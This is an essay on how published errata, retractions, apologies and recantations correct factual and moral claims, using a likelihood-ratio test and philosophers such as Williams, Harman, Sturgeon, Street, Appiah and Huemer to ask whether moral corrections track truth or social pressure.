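# How writing corrects factual and moral errors, and whether moral corrections track the truth

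## What counts as a correction, and what it takes for one to track the truth

A correction is a later text that marks an earlier claim as wrong by amending, withdrawing or disowning it. Scientific journals, newspapers and encyclopedias routinely correct factual mistakes, and many have written procedures for doing so. People also correct moral claims in writing, but with much less procedure. For example, a company apologises for how it treated its workers, a politician disowns a cause he once championed, or a publisher drops an author over something she said.

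When a journal withdraws a paper, readers usually infer that something in it was wrong. It is an open question whether an apology or a recantation supports the same inference about a moral claim. Some people think moral corrections mostly reflect social pressure, meaning the rewards and penalties for saying something, whether or not it is true. Others think they follow moral truth, much as retractions follow errors of fact. A third view is that they follow evidence and consistency, so that people drop a moral claim when the factual claims it rests on turn out to be false or when it conflicts with their other beliefs. Comparing these views requires a list of the forms corrections take and a test of whether a correction carries any information about the claim it corrects.

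### Notices in the published record

Medical publishing has the most settled vocabulary for corrections. An erratum, which journals also call a corrigendum, is a published notice that fixes an error and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *Correcting the Literature*, a guide from the Council of Science Editors, reserves errata for errors in a small part of "an otherwise reliable article".

One widely read example is a study of black plastic kitchen utensils, which was corrected twice. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, corrected a multiplication error. They had estimated that contaminated utensils give a person 34,700 nanograms a day of BDE-209, a flame retardant, and had compared this with the US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60 kg adult that dose is 420,000 nanograms a day, but they had printed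 42,000. The correction lowered the estimated intake from about 83% of the reference dose to about 8%, and they rewrote the sentence saying that the intake "would approach" the dose. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025), in a second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, cut the intake itself to 7,900 nanograms, under 2% of the dose, because they had misread a formula. They kept their core finding, that flame retardants contaminate goods made from recycled plastic, and repeated that more regulation is needed. The two notices changed the quantities but not the judgement about what ought to happen, although some readers had surely taken the original quantities as support for it. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder reply that the study was never meant to establish whether the exposure was acceptable.

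A retraction is a publisher's or author's formal withdrawal of a whole published work. In July 2025 the journal *Science* retracted a 2010 paper reporting that a bacterium could use arsenic in place of phosphorus. The editors said that the experiments did not support the key conclusion and that the signs of arsenic came from poorly purified samples, according to *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) from Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions. The editors did not allege misconduct, and most of the authors signed a letter standing by their data.

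Many retractions have little to do with a false claim. *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a paper on Long COVID treatments because the authors had left out the dosing of metformin, one of the drugs in the trial, and published a new version the same day, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026). In one of the sample notices that CSE reprints, two editors withdrew a pair of chemistry papers from their journals because the papers duplicated each other. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, also accepts moral grounds. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance on Expressions* lists plagiarism and unethical research alongside unreliable findings. *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, from the US National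 Library of Medicine (NLM), explains that NLM's labels in PubMed, its index of biomedical papers, do not distinguish honest error from misconduct. A count of retractions in that index therefore includes both false results and sound results that were published improperly.

An expression of concern is an editor's notice that an article may be unreliable. COPE recommends one when the concerns are credible but the editor doesn't yet have enough information to choose between a correction and a retraction. The inquiry can end with no change, with a correction or retraction, or with the concerns unresolved, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A 2001 paper about "Study 329", a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in 12- to 18-year-olds, now carries an expression of concern. The paper's authors called the drug safe and effective,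 but a 2015 reanalysis found it ineffective and unsafe for that age group. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal attached the notice in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and its publisher.

Journals try to keep disagreement out of corrections. *Corrections and Version Control*, the rule of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), restricts corrections to errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time of publication. "Matters of debate" belong in letters or new papers. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Critics of the arsenic paper had raised contamination by 2011. According to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, two papers from 2012 suggested that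 the microbe merely stored arsenic away unusually well. The original authors replied that those experiments had not faithfully reproduced their conditions. *Science* did not retract the paper then because it reserved editors' retractions for manipulated data. The evidence against the paper had barely changed by 2025, but the journal's editor in chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that year that its standards had expanded.

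Nearly every contested moral claim is a matter of debate in ICMJE's sense. No journal prints an erratum for such a claim, and most corrections come from the people who made it or those who object to it.

### Recantations, sanctions and apologies

A recantation is a person's public statement that they no longer hold a view they once defended. In 1633 Galileo, on trial before the Roman Inquisition, recanted the claim that the Earth moves around the Sun. The claim was right, and he very probably went on believing it. If so, his recantation was a case of preference falsification, in which social pressure leads a person to publicly state a view they do not privately hold.

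A reputational sanction is a loss of standing, work or audience that others impose on someone for what they said or did. Felisa Wolfe-Simon, lead author of the arsenic paper, withdrew from science after intense online criticism, Retraction Watch reports, although the editors of *Science* believed that none of the authors had committed deliberate fraud. A sanction doesn't itself state what the person got wrong, so it becomes a correction only when somebody writes that down. Those who join in may object to different things, such as the claim itself, how it was made, or the publicity around it.

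Apologies have more structure. For example, a hospital might have kept tissue from dead patients for research without asking their families. That practice rests on a moral claim, stated or not, that a hospital may do this. A full apology would admit the act (we kept the tissue), admit that it was wrong (we should not have done so without asking), accept blame (the fault was ours) and promise change (from now on we will ask).

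Only the admission that the act was wrong corrects the moral claim. The hospital could admit that it kept the tissue and still defend the practice. It could promise to ask in future because a new law requires it or because lawsuits are expensive. Accepting blame is less clear-cut, since blame in the strict sense presupposes a wrong. But people often accept blame for something narrower, such as the distress families felt when they found out, while holding that the decision was justified. A new director can also correct the moral claim completely without accepting blame, by saying that the practice was wrong but that nobody now at the hospital was at fault.

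Real apologies often stop short of that admission. In *JAMA's landmark antidepressant study still doesn’t tell the whole story*, a newsletter article critical of the study, Demasi describes a twenty-year-old paper on antidepressants in pregnancy whose authors had not disclosed many of their financial ties to drug makers. The authors apologised and wrote that they regretted having "failed to include disclosures", but maintained that there had been "no inherent conflict of interest", since the paper did not evaluate any one company's drug. The word "failed" could be read generously as conceding a duty to disclose, but the authors still held that the ties posed no conflict. The black-plastic notices are an extreme case, in which Liu and colleagues apologised for "any inconvenience caused" but corrected only arithmetic and made no moral claim.

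### When a correction is evidence of error

A correction process tracks the truth when it corrects wrong claims more often than right ones because they are wrong. The measurable part of this definition is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance that a wrong claim gets corrected) ÷ (chance that a right claim gets corrected)

If the ratio is 1, a correction is no evidence of error. Above 1, a correction makes error more probable, and below 1 it makes error less probable. Multiplying the odds that a claim is wrong before anyone corrects it by the ratio gives the odds after a correction, which can then be converted to a probability.

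Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, so the starting odds of error are 1 to 9. An attentive editor corrects 30% of the wrong claims and 0.3% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. On average, the editor corrects 30 wrong claims and 2.7 right ones, so about 92% of the corrected claims were wrong. The starting odds also matter. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims had been wrong, only about half of the claims the same editor corrected would have been wrong.

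Suppose instead that corrections depend only on popularity, with 20% of unpopular claims and 1% of popular ones corrected. If wrong and right claims are equally likely to be unpopular, both are corrected at the same rate, the ratio is 1, and a corrected claim is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a claim picked at random. But if 60% of wrong claims and only 30% of right ones are unpopular, the chance of correction is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1% = 12.4% for a wrong claim and 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7% for a right one. The ratio is then about 1.85, and a corrected claim is wrong about 17% of the time. If right claims are the ones more often unpopular, as was roughly the case for Galileo's judges, a correction is mild evidence that the claim is right.

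| What drives correction | Wrong claims corrected (of 100) | Right claims corrected (of 900) | Likelihood ratio | Share of corrected claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, with few false alarms | 30 | 2.7 | 100 | 92% |
| Popularity; 30% of wrong and 30% of right claims unpopular | 6.7 | 60.3 | 1 | 10% |
| Popularity; 60% of wrong and 30% of right claims unpopular | 12.4 | 60.3 | 1.85 | 17% |
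| Popularity; 30% of wrong and 60% of right claims unpopular | 6.7 | 111.6 | 0.54 | 6% |
| Pressure chooses which claims to examine; examination finds error | 9 | 0.9 | 90 | 91% |

A process driven only by pressure can therefore still carry some information about error, provided that pressure falls more heavily on wrong claims. That information may be weak, and a rise from 10% to 17% should not settle many arguments. It also matters why unpopularity and error go together. If people turn against a claim because they have seen the harm it does, its unpopularity is evidence of the error, and the process tracks the truth indirectly. If the two merely happened to coincide for a decade, the ratio returns to 1 when the coincidence ends, and the process never met the "because they are wrong" condition in the definition.

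In the last row of the table, outside pressure picks 10% of all claims for scrutiny, regardless of whether they are right. Scrutiny then leads to the correction of 90% of the wrong claims picked and 1% of the right ones. Every correction in this example starts with pressure, but the likelihood ratio is still 90. Coverage suffers, however, because 91 of the 100 wrong claims remain uncorrected.

A *New York Times* reporter's inquiry set the arsenic retraction in motion, and a lawsuit probably prompted the notice on Study 329. The lawyer who sued thinks so, and so does a coauthor of the 2015 reanalysis. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports that a judge later dismissed the suit. How much each notice counts as evidence depends on whether the same pressure would have produced the same notice against a sound paper. At *Science* it probably would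 not have, or at least not often. Thorp told Retraction Watch that he needs a serious and technically detailed challenge, and data that the journal can assess even if the authors decline to take part. Study 329 is harder to judge because the notice did not specify the concerns and the journal's owner would not discuss the review.

Study 329 also illustrates poor coverage, since the paper went 24 years without any mark and gathered 451 citations. Even with the attentive editor in the first example, 70 of the roughly 967 uncorrected claims are wrong, or about 7%, compared with 10% of claims at the start. The absence of a correction is therefore weak evidence that a claim is right, however good the corrections are.

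### What "wrong" can mean for a moral claim

The test requires a sense of "wrong" that does not depend on who objected. This is easy for the black-plastic figure, because 7,000 times 60 is 420,000 whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether any comparable standard exists for a moral claim, such as the claim that a teacher may beat a pupil who learns slowly. The test can go ahead without settling that disagreement by using two senses of "wrong".

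Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true, and others false, regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can say that beating slow pupils was wrong even in a century when most parents and teachers approved of it.

A claim may also be wrong in the sense that the people who hold it would reject it if they reflected on it, knowing the relevant facts and applying their own principles evenly. A teacher who defends beating children because it makes them learn loses that defence if they learn no better. A teacher who thinks that no employer may strike a slow worker has to explain why a child is different. This sense requires no moral facts beyond people's own commitments, so someone who rejects moral realism can use it. But two people who start from different commitments may reflect with equal care and reach different conclusions, and the claim is then wrong for one of them and not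 for the other. A realist will add that a well-informed and perfectly consistent fanatic is still mistaken.

"Wrong" does not mean "what most people now reject" in either sense. If it did, social pressure would pass the test automatically, because the opinion that causes the correction would also make the claim wrong. Any society that enforced its views efficiently, including one with an Inquisition, would have a high likelihood ratio.

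The ratio is harder to estimate for moral corrections than for factual ones. Someone can in principle rerun experiments to find out how often journals retract sound results. Moral claims have no comparable check that all sides accept, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence about whether people who recant have changed their minds and whether moral opinion moves in a direction that arguments and facts would predict.

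### A learner that has only the text

A language model in its first and largest stage of training cannot check a correction against what it describes, as human readers sometimes can by redoing the sum or asking the person who apologised. In this stage, called next-token prediction, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train the model to predict each token from those before it. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. It never checks whether the text is true or whether the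 conduct in it is right. Later stages, such as rewarding answers that people rate highly, start from the model this stage produced.

A model trained to predict text gains from distinguishing what is true from what is merely believed only where the distinction improves its predictions. If writers condemned a practice in exactly those cases where it was wrong and most people also disapproved of it, a model that had learned "wrong" and a model that had learned "disapproved of" would make the same predictions, so training could not favour either. Their predictions would differ only on writing that separates the two, such as a reformer's attack on the consensus of her day, or a passage whose author accepts that a view is popular but denies that it is right.

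Text often contains evidence of whether a factual claim is true or merely believed. The figure of 42,000 conflicts with the 7,000 and the 60 a few words earlier, and with correct arithmetic elsewhere. Retractions even carry a standard label, since NLM adds the phrase "Retraction in" to the PubMed record of a withdrawn article. Moral corrections have no such label, and how much a model could learn from them about right and wrong depends on their likelihood ratio. If that ratio is near 1, a model could predict every apology and recantation perfectly and still have learned almost nothing from them about which of the disowned views were mistaken. Researchers have begun to run experiments on what models learn from conflicting text.

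A correction also has to appear where readers will see it. Demasi reports that the free online text of the pregnancy study still carries the incomplete disclosures, while the correction is in the journal's correspondence pages. *JAMA* told her that its procedure at the time was to append such notices to the end of the article's PDF. A person or model that reads only the web version sees the original disclosures with no notice that they were corrected.

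## The view that moral corrections record social pressure

A newspaper columnist might write that teachers should cane slow pupils, then apologise thirty years later, after most of the country has turned against caning. On the view that moral corrections record social pressure, the change in public opinion fully explains the apology. This explanation doesn't assume that the column was wrong, so readers learn from the apology what most people now think of caning, but not whether caning is wrong.

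The columnist may be sincere. Some people recant without meaning it, and the economist Timur Kuran has a theory of when they do. But the pressure view also covers people who really change their minds, because it holds that society formed their new belief just as it had formed the old one. The best arguments for this come from philosophers who were writing about moral belief in general rather than about apologies, and not all of them would accept the conclusion. Some of their arguments are debunking arguments, which trace a belief to causes that would have produced it whether or not it was true.

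### Agreement in science and agreement in ethics

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams thinks science and ethics differ in what could best explain agreement. People often say the difference is that scientists end up agreeing and moralists don't, but Williams allows that human beings might one day agree about ethics too. In science, the best explanation of agreement could be that the answer represents how things are. He sees no hope of such an explanation in ethics, at least for general questions about right and wrong.

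Some philosophers object that "how things are" explains nothing even in science. If we describe the world using our current beliefs, they are bound to match it, and if we don't describe it at all, we have nothing to explain them with. Williams answers that we can describe the world using only the beliefs that depend least on our own peculiarities. He calls the result the absolute conception of the world, a picture that investigators very unlike us could also reach. Mass would presumably belong in it, but the greenness of grass would not, because it depends on our kind of eyes, although Williams still thinks we know that grass is green.

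Moral views depend on a point of view, as colours do, but Williams argues that explaining them would not justify them. An explanation of colour vision does justify it, because it shows how our eyes give us reliable information about surfaces, and we go on calling grass green. An explanation of moral views would come from the social sciences, and it would show how those views help people get along in one society or another. A society that canes its children could easily have views that do this, but the explanation would not settle the moral question of whether its way of life is good.

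Williams also asks for a theory of error, an explanation of why people got something wrong. The editors of *Science* could explain the arsenic paper's error by its poorly purified samples. A historian can likewise explain why Victorian parents approved of caning, perhaps by their religion and their own schooling. But the same kinds of facts explain why parents now disapprove, and the two explanations don't show which view is mistaken.

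Williams allows that many moral corrections can track the truth, especially those involving what he calls thick concepts. These concepts, such as *coward*, *lie* and *brutality*, both describe and evaluate, and whether they apply depends on the facts. If a newspaper calls a soldier a coward for leaving his post, then learns that he had gone to fetch help and withdraws the word, the withdrawal tracks the truth much as an erratum does. Williams is more doubtful when people question the concept itself. A town that stops calling women unchaste, for example, has usually not discovered anything new about the women. He even thinks that such reflection can destroy knowledge, because people who used the old concept confidently knew things through it that their more reflective grandchildren can no longer assert.

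So his argument supports the pressure view when people change their moral standard, but not when they change their beliefs about the facts they apply it to. The columnist's apology could reflect either kind of change. If the columnist had believed that caning helped slow pupils learn and then found out that it didn't, that discovery, rather than pressure, might explain the apology.

Hilary Putnam questions the absolute conception in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. He points out that "supply" and "demand" cannot be defined in the language of physics, so it makes no sense to ask a physicist how they are related. Williams knows this, and treats such vocabularies as local perspectives that the absolute conception could in principle explain. But a statistics office that revises an unemployment figure is fixing a real mistake, even though physicists don't need the concept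 of unemployment. The absence of wrongness from physics is therefore a poor reason to attribute an apology to social pressure, and the lack of a theory of error for moral judgments is a better one.

David Wiggins, another British philosopher, replied to Williams that people sometimes agree because there is nothing else to think. Nearly everyone who can add believes that seven and five make twelve, because anyone who understands the question and works through it is left with only one answer. This explains the agreement without supposing that the number twelve acts on anyone's brain or that the belief is an accident of upbringing. Wiggins thought that some moral beliefs are like this, including the belief that slavery is unjust. If he is right, a former defender of slavery may recant because he has finally followed the reasons to the only conclusion they leave open.

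The difficulty for Wiggins is that intelligent people did think something else about slavery, for a very long time. He needs to explain what they missed, which brings back Williams's demand for a theory of error. Williams also rejects the comparison with mathematics, because any consistent piece of mathematics can be accepted alongside the rest, whereas consistent moral outlooks can conflict. Still, Wiggins's reply seems to work against one quick argument for the pressure view, that a belief must come from social causes if no physical process carries the truth to the believer, because that argument would make arithmetic a product of social pressure too.

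### The proton and the burning cat

Gilbert Harman starts from single judgements instead of long-run agreement. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of his 1977 book *The Nature of Morality*, he compares a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton" with a passer-by who sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. Neither of them reasons consciously. His argument runs roughly as follows:

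1. An observation is evidence for a claim only if the truth of the claim helps to explain why someone made the observation.
2. The proton helps to explain the physicist's thought, because it caused the trail that she saw.
3. The wrongness of the act does not help to explain the passer-by's thought. What the children did, together with the moral sensibility that the passer-by got from his upbringing, is enough.
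4. So the physicist's thought is evidence about protons, and the passer-by's thought is evidence only about the passer-by.

Harman says that all observation depends on theory, so his argument doesn't require science to have pure observations that ethics lacks. He also says that we test moral principles against particular judgements all the time. A doctor who can save either five accident victims or one other should save the five, which seems to confirm the principle that five lives outweigh one. The principle fails when the doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. But this tests one part of our moral thinking against another, and Harman objects that nothing outside our thinking enters the test.

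Harman also considers children who burn the cat *because* it is wrong. He argues that their belief that it is wrong, rather than the wrongness itself, explains what they do. They would presumably have done the same if the belief had been false.

The first premise is too strong, as Harman says in his next chapter. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, yet we have evidence for them because they consist of facts about particular Americans. If moral facts similarly consisted of facts about interests and needs, we could have evidence for them too. Harman found no precise way in that chapter to reduce moral facts to these other facts. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, notes that Harman was not a moral sceptic and later defended such a reduction, along with a form of relativism.

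Nicholas Sturgeon attacked the third premise. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) gives his test: if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have held had the assumption been false. In Sturgeon's example, if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led him to order the extermination of the Jews, and so would not have ordered it. His depravity therefore seems relevant to explaining both what he did and our judgment that he was depraved. The same test applies to the children and the cat. For their act not to have been wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as washing the cat, and then nobody would have condemned them.

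Sturgeon relies on the widely accepted principle that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect. Harman could instead ask us to suppose that the children do exactly the same thing to the cat but it isn't wrong. The passer-by would still condemn it. Sturgeon grants this, but replies that the same problem arises for the physicist. If her theory were so badly mistaken that such trails did not indicate protons, she would still have thought she saw one. By this standard protons are as irrelevant to explaining her judgment as wrongness is to explaining the passer-by's, so Harman has found no special problem for ethics.

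Harman replied in a 1986 paper that the test is too weak. People who believe in moral explanations have to explain how an act's wrongness could lead anyone to disapprove of it, and showing that she wouldn't have disapproved if the act hadn't been wrong doesn't explain this. A similar problem arises with an alarm that has a siren and a flashing light on one circuit, where only the siren wakes a sleeping guard. If the light had not flashed, the guard would not have woken, because the siren would have been off too. The cat's pain may likewise have caused the disapproval, with the act's wrongness playing no more part than the light did in waking the guard.

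According to Cline, Sturgeon answers that this line of thought would eliminate far too much. Physical processes underlie every belief and every strand of DNA, so one could say that the physics is always the real explanation and that beliefs and genes explain nothing, but hardly anyone wants to say that about genes.

Cline raises a different problem for Sturgeon. The most convincing moral explanations use thick concepts, such as the claim that racial oppression caused protest and instability in apartheid South Africa. For the sake of argument, Cline assumes the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen's theory that words like "oppressive" are not evaluative in meaning, and that speakers convey the condemnation through attitudes they share with their audience. If so, the apartheid explanation is true but not distinctively moral. The remaining explanations use thin words like "good", such as the claim that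 Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize, and they are much less convincing. Cline admits that Väyrynen's theory is controversial.

### What follows for an apology

We can't explain the first black-plastic corrigendum without mentioning a mistake in arithmetic. If Harman is right, we can explain the columnist's apology by mentioning only the column, the readers who complained, and the attitudes that those readers and the columnist had absorbed by then. Someone who thinks caning is fine could accept that explanation, because it doesn't assume that the column was wrong.

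On Sturgeon's test, by contrast, the column's wrongness does help to explain the apology. If the column had not been wrong, it would have recommended extra lessons instead of the cane, nobody would have complained, and the columnist would not have apologised. But a correction can pass this test and still replace a true claim with a false one. If Galileo had taught the false view that the Sun goes round the Earth, he would not have had to recant, so by the same test the truth of what he taught helps to explain his recantation.

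The likelihood ratio is more useful here, and it can be high even if wrongness never causes anything. If readers complain mainly about columns that defend hurting people, and the wrong columns are wrong mainly because they defend it, an apology is evidence of error. Harman's premises don't exclude this. A defender of the pressure view can bring the ratio down to 1 only by adding that what readers complain about is unrelated to what makes a claim wrong. Harman did not argue for that, although the philosopher Sharon Street has argued for something close to it.

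### Street's dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) begins with the premise that natural selection has heavily influenced what humans value. People who cared for their children and returned favours left more descendants than people who did neither. Street then asks moral realists how their independent moral truths relate to natural selection.

Realists can say that natural selection's influence on our values has no relation to the independent moral truths. In that case, selection pushed our values towards whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those values matched the truths.

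Or they can say that there is a relation, because our ancestors were more likely to survive and reproduce if they grasped moral truths. Street regards this as a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one. A parent who feels strongly that she must feed her child is more likely to have surviving children whether or not there is an independent truth that she must, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation.

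Street accepts that people reflect on their values, but she argues that this does not easily solve the problem, because they test some values against others that selection has also influenced. She concludes that we should give up the idea of independent moral truths, but not morality itself. Her dilemma does not affect the sense of "wrong" that rests only on people's own commitments.

Natural selection is also far too slow to explain why a columnist changed his mind in thirty years. Applying the dilemma to corrections means replacing selection with faster influences, such as schooling, fashion and the wish to fit in with friends. The argument then loses some of its force, because it is much easier to see how these influences could favour true moral beliefs than how selection could. A society could turn against caning because people heard from those who had been caned, or because teachers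 compared results. Social influence includes evidence and argument as well as ridicule, and the dilemma gives no reason to think that ridicule dominates. Michael Huemer, defending realism, adds that moral opinion has moved in one direction for too long to be drifting. The pressure view therefore needs evidence about actual moral change.

### Duelling and foot-binding

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied several practices that collapsed quickly after surviving centuries of criticism, and asked what was new when each one ended. In his account, the arguments against them were not new.

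The end of duelling in Britain is one case. The Church had long condemned duelling, and English law treated a killing in a duel as murder. In the early seventeenth century Francis Bacon, then attorney general, prosecuted duellists and ridiculed their reasoning. Yet the Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829, while he was prime minister. A gentleman who refused a challenge risked disgrace, whatever he thought of the arguments. Within a few decades the practice had all but died out in Britain. Appiah argues that this happened because duelling had stopped conferring honour. It had distinguished gentlemen from everyone else until men in trade took it up and newspapers made fun of it. Bacon had predicted that gentlemen would abandon the duel when it spread to people of lower rank.

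Foot-binding in China followed a similar course. Chinese critics had written about the pain it caused little girls centuries before it ended, and the Qing emperors tried and failed to ban it in the seventeenth century. In the late nineteenth century, educated reformers such as Kang Youwei began to argue that the custom made other nations ridicule China. Chinese and foreign campaigners founded societies against it, and the practice collapsed over roughly a generation.

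These histories are strong evidence that good arguments were not enough to end either practice, but much weaker evidence that both would have ended just the same without them. Stronger evidence would be a practice that became shameful without anyone arguing that it was wrong, but critics had been arguing against both of these practices all along.

The pressure view fits the end of duelling better than the end of foot-binding. Members of the anti-foot-binding societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise makes sense if many parents already disliked the custom but feared that a daughter with natural feet would never find a husband. Such parents had accepted the argument against foot-binding but could not act on it without other families' pledges. By contrast, if gentlemen gave up duelling because shopkeepers had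 started doing it, their reason had nothing to do with the wrongness of killing a man over an insult.

Appiah doesn't conclude that arguments are useless. He thinks a sense of honour can serve morality, and he hopes reformers will use it against honour killings today. But his cases make it harder to infer moral truth from a correction, because the fear of disgrace kept both practices going before it helped to end them. A man who apologised in 1800 for refusing a challenge to a duel could have had the same motive as a man who apologised in 1860 for issuing one.

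If shame could have been used equally well to enforce either side, something else must have determined which side it enforced. Arguments may have done so, by leaving dueling and foot-binding with few respectable defenders when circumstances turned against them. Shame would then explain the timing of the change and arguments its direction, much as an outside complaint can prompt a journal to examine a paper that turns out to be unsound. Two practices that almost everyone is now glad to be rid of cannot establish this, because they leave out cases where shame suppressed something harmless, as when teachers in many countries shamed left-handed children into writing with their right hands.

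## The view that moral corrections track moral truth

Two practices are too few to show where moral opinion is heading. The philosopher Michael Huemer looks at many practices, in many countries, over several centuries, and argues that opinion about them has moved in one direction because people have gradually been learning moral truths. If he is right, the columnist who apologises for defending the cane is part of a process that removes moral errors much as journals remove factual ones, though far more slowly.

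### Huemer's argument

The direction of change is "liberal", according to Huemer (2015), in *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics*, but he uses the word very broadly. A liberal in his sense treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every moral philosopher today would qualify. His argument runs roughly as follows:

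1. Over the past few centuries, societies across the world have moved towards liberal values on many issues, including slavery, torture, conquest and the status of women.
2. These changes fit together, because they all express equal respect for persons.
3. Explanations that leave out moral truth can account for single changes, but not for the whole pattern.
4. If liberal values are correct and people have some ability to discover moral truths, the pattern is what we should expect.
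5. So the best explanation is that people have gradually learned that liberal values are correct.

Huemer's evidence includes changes in attitudes to slavery, democracy and conquest. Aristotle approved of waging war to capture slaves, and the Book of Exodus exempts a master from punishment if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two. Slavery is now illegal in every country. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are today. Rulers once boasted of their conquests, but in 1958 France let Guinea leave its empire after a referendum. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

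Huemer thinks that reason can grasp some moral truths, as it grasps mathematical ones, but that emotion, self-interest and upbringing usually get in the way. In his account, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours and so recognise slightly more of the moral truth. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but refused to extend it to atheists, because he thought they had no reason to keep their promises. Once Locke's readers had accepted toleration for believers, later reformers could argue for including atheists. Huemer says reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and because many of them are writers, professors or political leaders.

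On Huemer's account, slavery ended because it was unjust. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, he argues, so people were likely to recognise the injustice sooner or later, and people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. His argument doesn't require most moral beliefs to be true, and he accepts that culture and genes strongly influence all of them. Sceptics have long cited moral disagreement between cultures as evidence against moral realism, and Huemer replies that growing agreement must then count in its favour.

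### Colonies, foragers and neckties

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects to how Huemer identifies the trend. In *Contra Huemer On Morals*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, one speaker points out that Europeans colonised more and more of the world for centuries after about 1450, so someone using Huemer's method in 1750 could have concluded that colonialism was a moral truth.

Huemer has a fairly good answer about conquest. He thinks most earlier societies admired it too, so Europeans before 1450 may have wanted colonies but lacked the means to take them. The later growth in colonies need not mean that more people approved of them. The answer works less well for slavery in the Americas, which Europeans came to defend with elaborate doctrines of race. Huemer could call that a setback, which his account allows. But much of his best evidence comes from the last two centuries,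 and progress over that period can't strongly confirm a theory that allows setbacks lasting three centuries.

Part of what Huemer calls progress may be a return to an earlier equality among men. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) reports that anthropologists have never recorded a group of nomadic foragers in which one man may give orders to another. If our distant ancestors lived the same way, equality among men was the rule until farming brought back kings and chiefs. The return is only partial, because foragers have typically treated outsiders brutally. In one survey of twentieth-century studies, warfare accounted for between 8% and 59% of male deaths, depending on the society.

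Huemer also cites the fall in Europe's murder rate, from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, but this may have little to do with values. Cofnas answers that the American rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans disapproved of murder any less before then. Better policing explains most of the fall. Huemer claims only that changing attitudes were one of several factors, and his case would be only slightly weaker without the murder figures. A fall in killing reflects a moral correction only where people used to think the killing was justified, as they did with duels.

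A speaker in Alexander's dialogue also questions whether the societies in Huemer's evidence changed independently. Important men wear neckties in France, Russia, China and Nigeria, but nobody infers from this that neckties are objectively correct. Men in these countries copied one another. India likewise became a parliamentary democracy partly because Britain was one.

Copying greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose each of ten societies is equally likely to drift in a liberal or an illiberal direction. The chance that all ten become more liberal is 1 in 1,024 if they drift independently, but 1 in 2 if nine copy the tenth. Huemer could reply that most countries also imported modern physics, and that this doesn't count against physics. But physicists in the importing country can repeat the experiments. It is harder to tell whether countries that imported moral opinions checked them or merely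 adopted the habits of a richer and better-armed neighbour.

### Explanations that leave out moral truth

Huemer rejects genetic explanations because the moral changes happened too quickly. For example, American racists didn't suddenly start having fewer children than everyone else in the 1960s. He rejects economic explanations because they account for too few of the changes. Industrial economies may have had less use for slaves, but that wouldn't explain why governments gave up torture or let women vote.

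His opponents reply that the changes were never separate. Alexander's dialogue gives the example of clothing, which has become plainer almost everywhere, from wigs to shoes, probably because ornate clothes stopped signalling wealth once ordinary people could afford them. A coherent pattern like this is good evidence of a common cause, but the cause doesn't have to be a truth that people are discovering.

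Cofnas suggests self-interest as one such cause. Most people dislike being bullied, so when majorities gain power they tend to demand protection from it, and their success encourages others. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the state's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Soon after the French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man, Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman. But the revolutionaries responded by banning women's clubs, and she died in the Terror.

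Cofnas asks why the American colonists went on keeping slaves if they had discovered that all men are equal. He thinks they were pursuing their own interests, as Freeman was pursuing hers. Huemer's account of Locke suggests instead that reformers see only a little further than their neighbours. The two explanations differ over who we should expect to lead a reform. If Cofnas is right about self-interest, it should mostly be the people who stand to gain. But many British abolitionists were in no danger of enslavement, and animal campaigners aren't at risk of the treatment they oppose.

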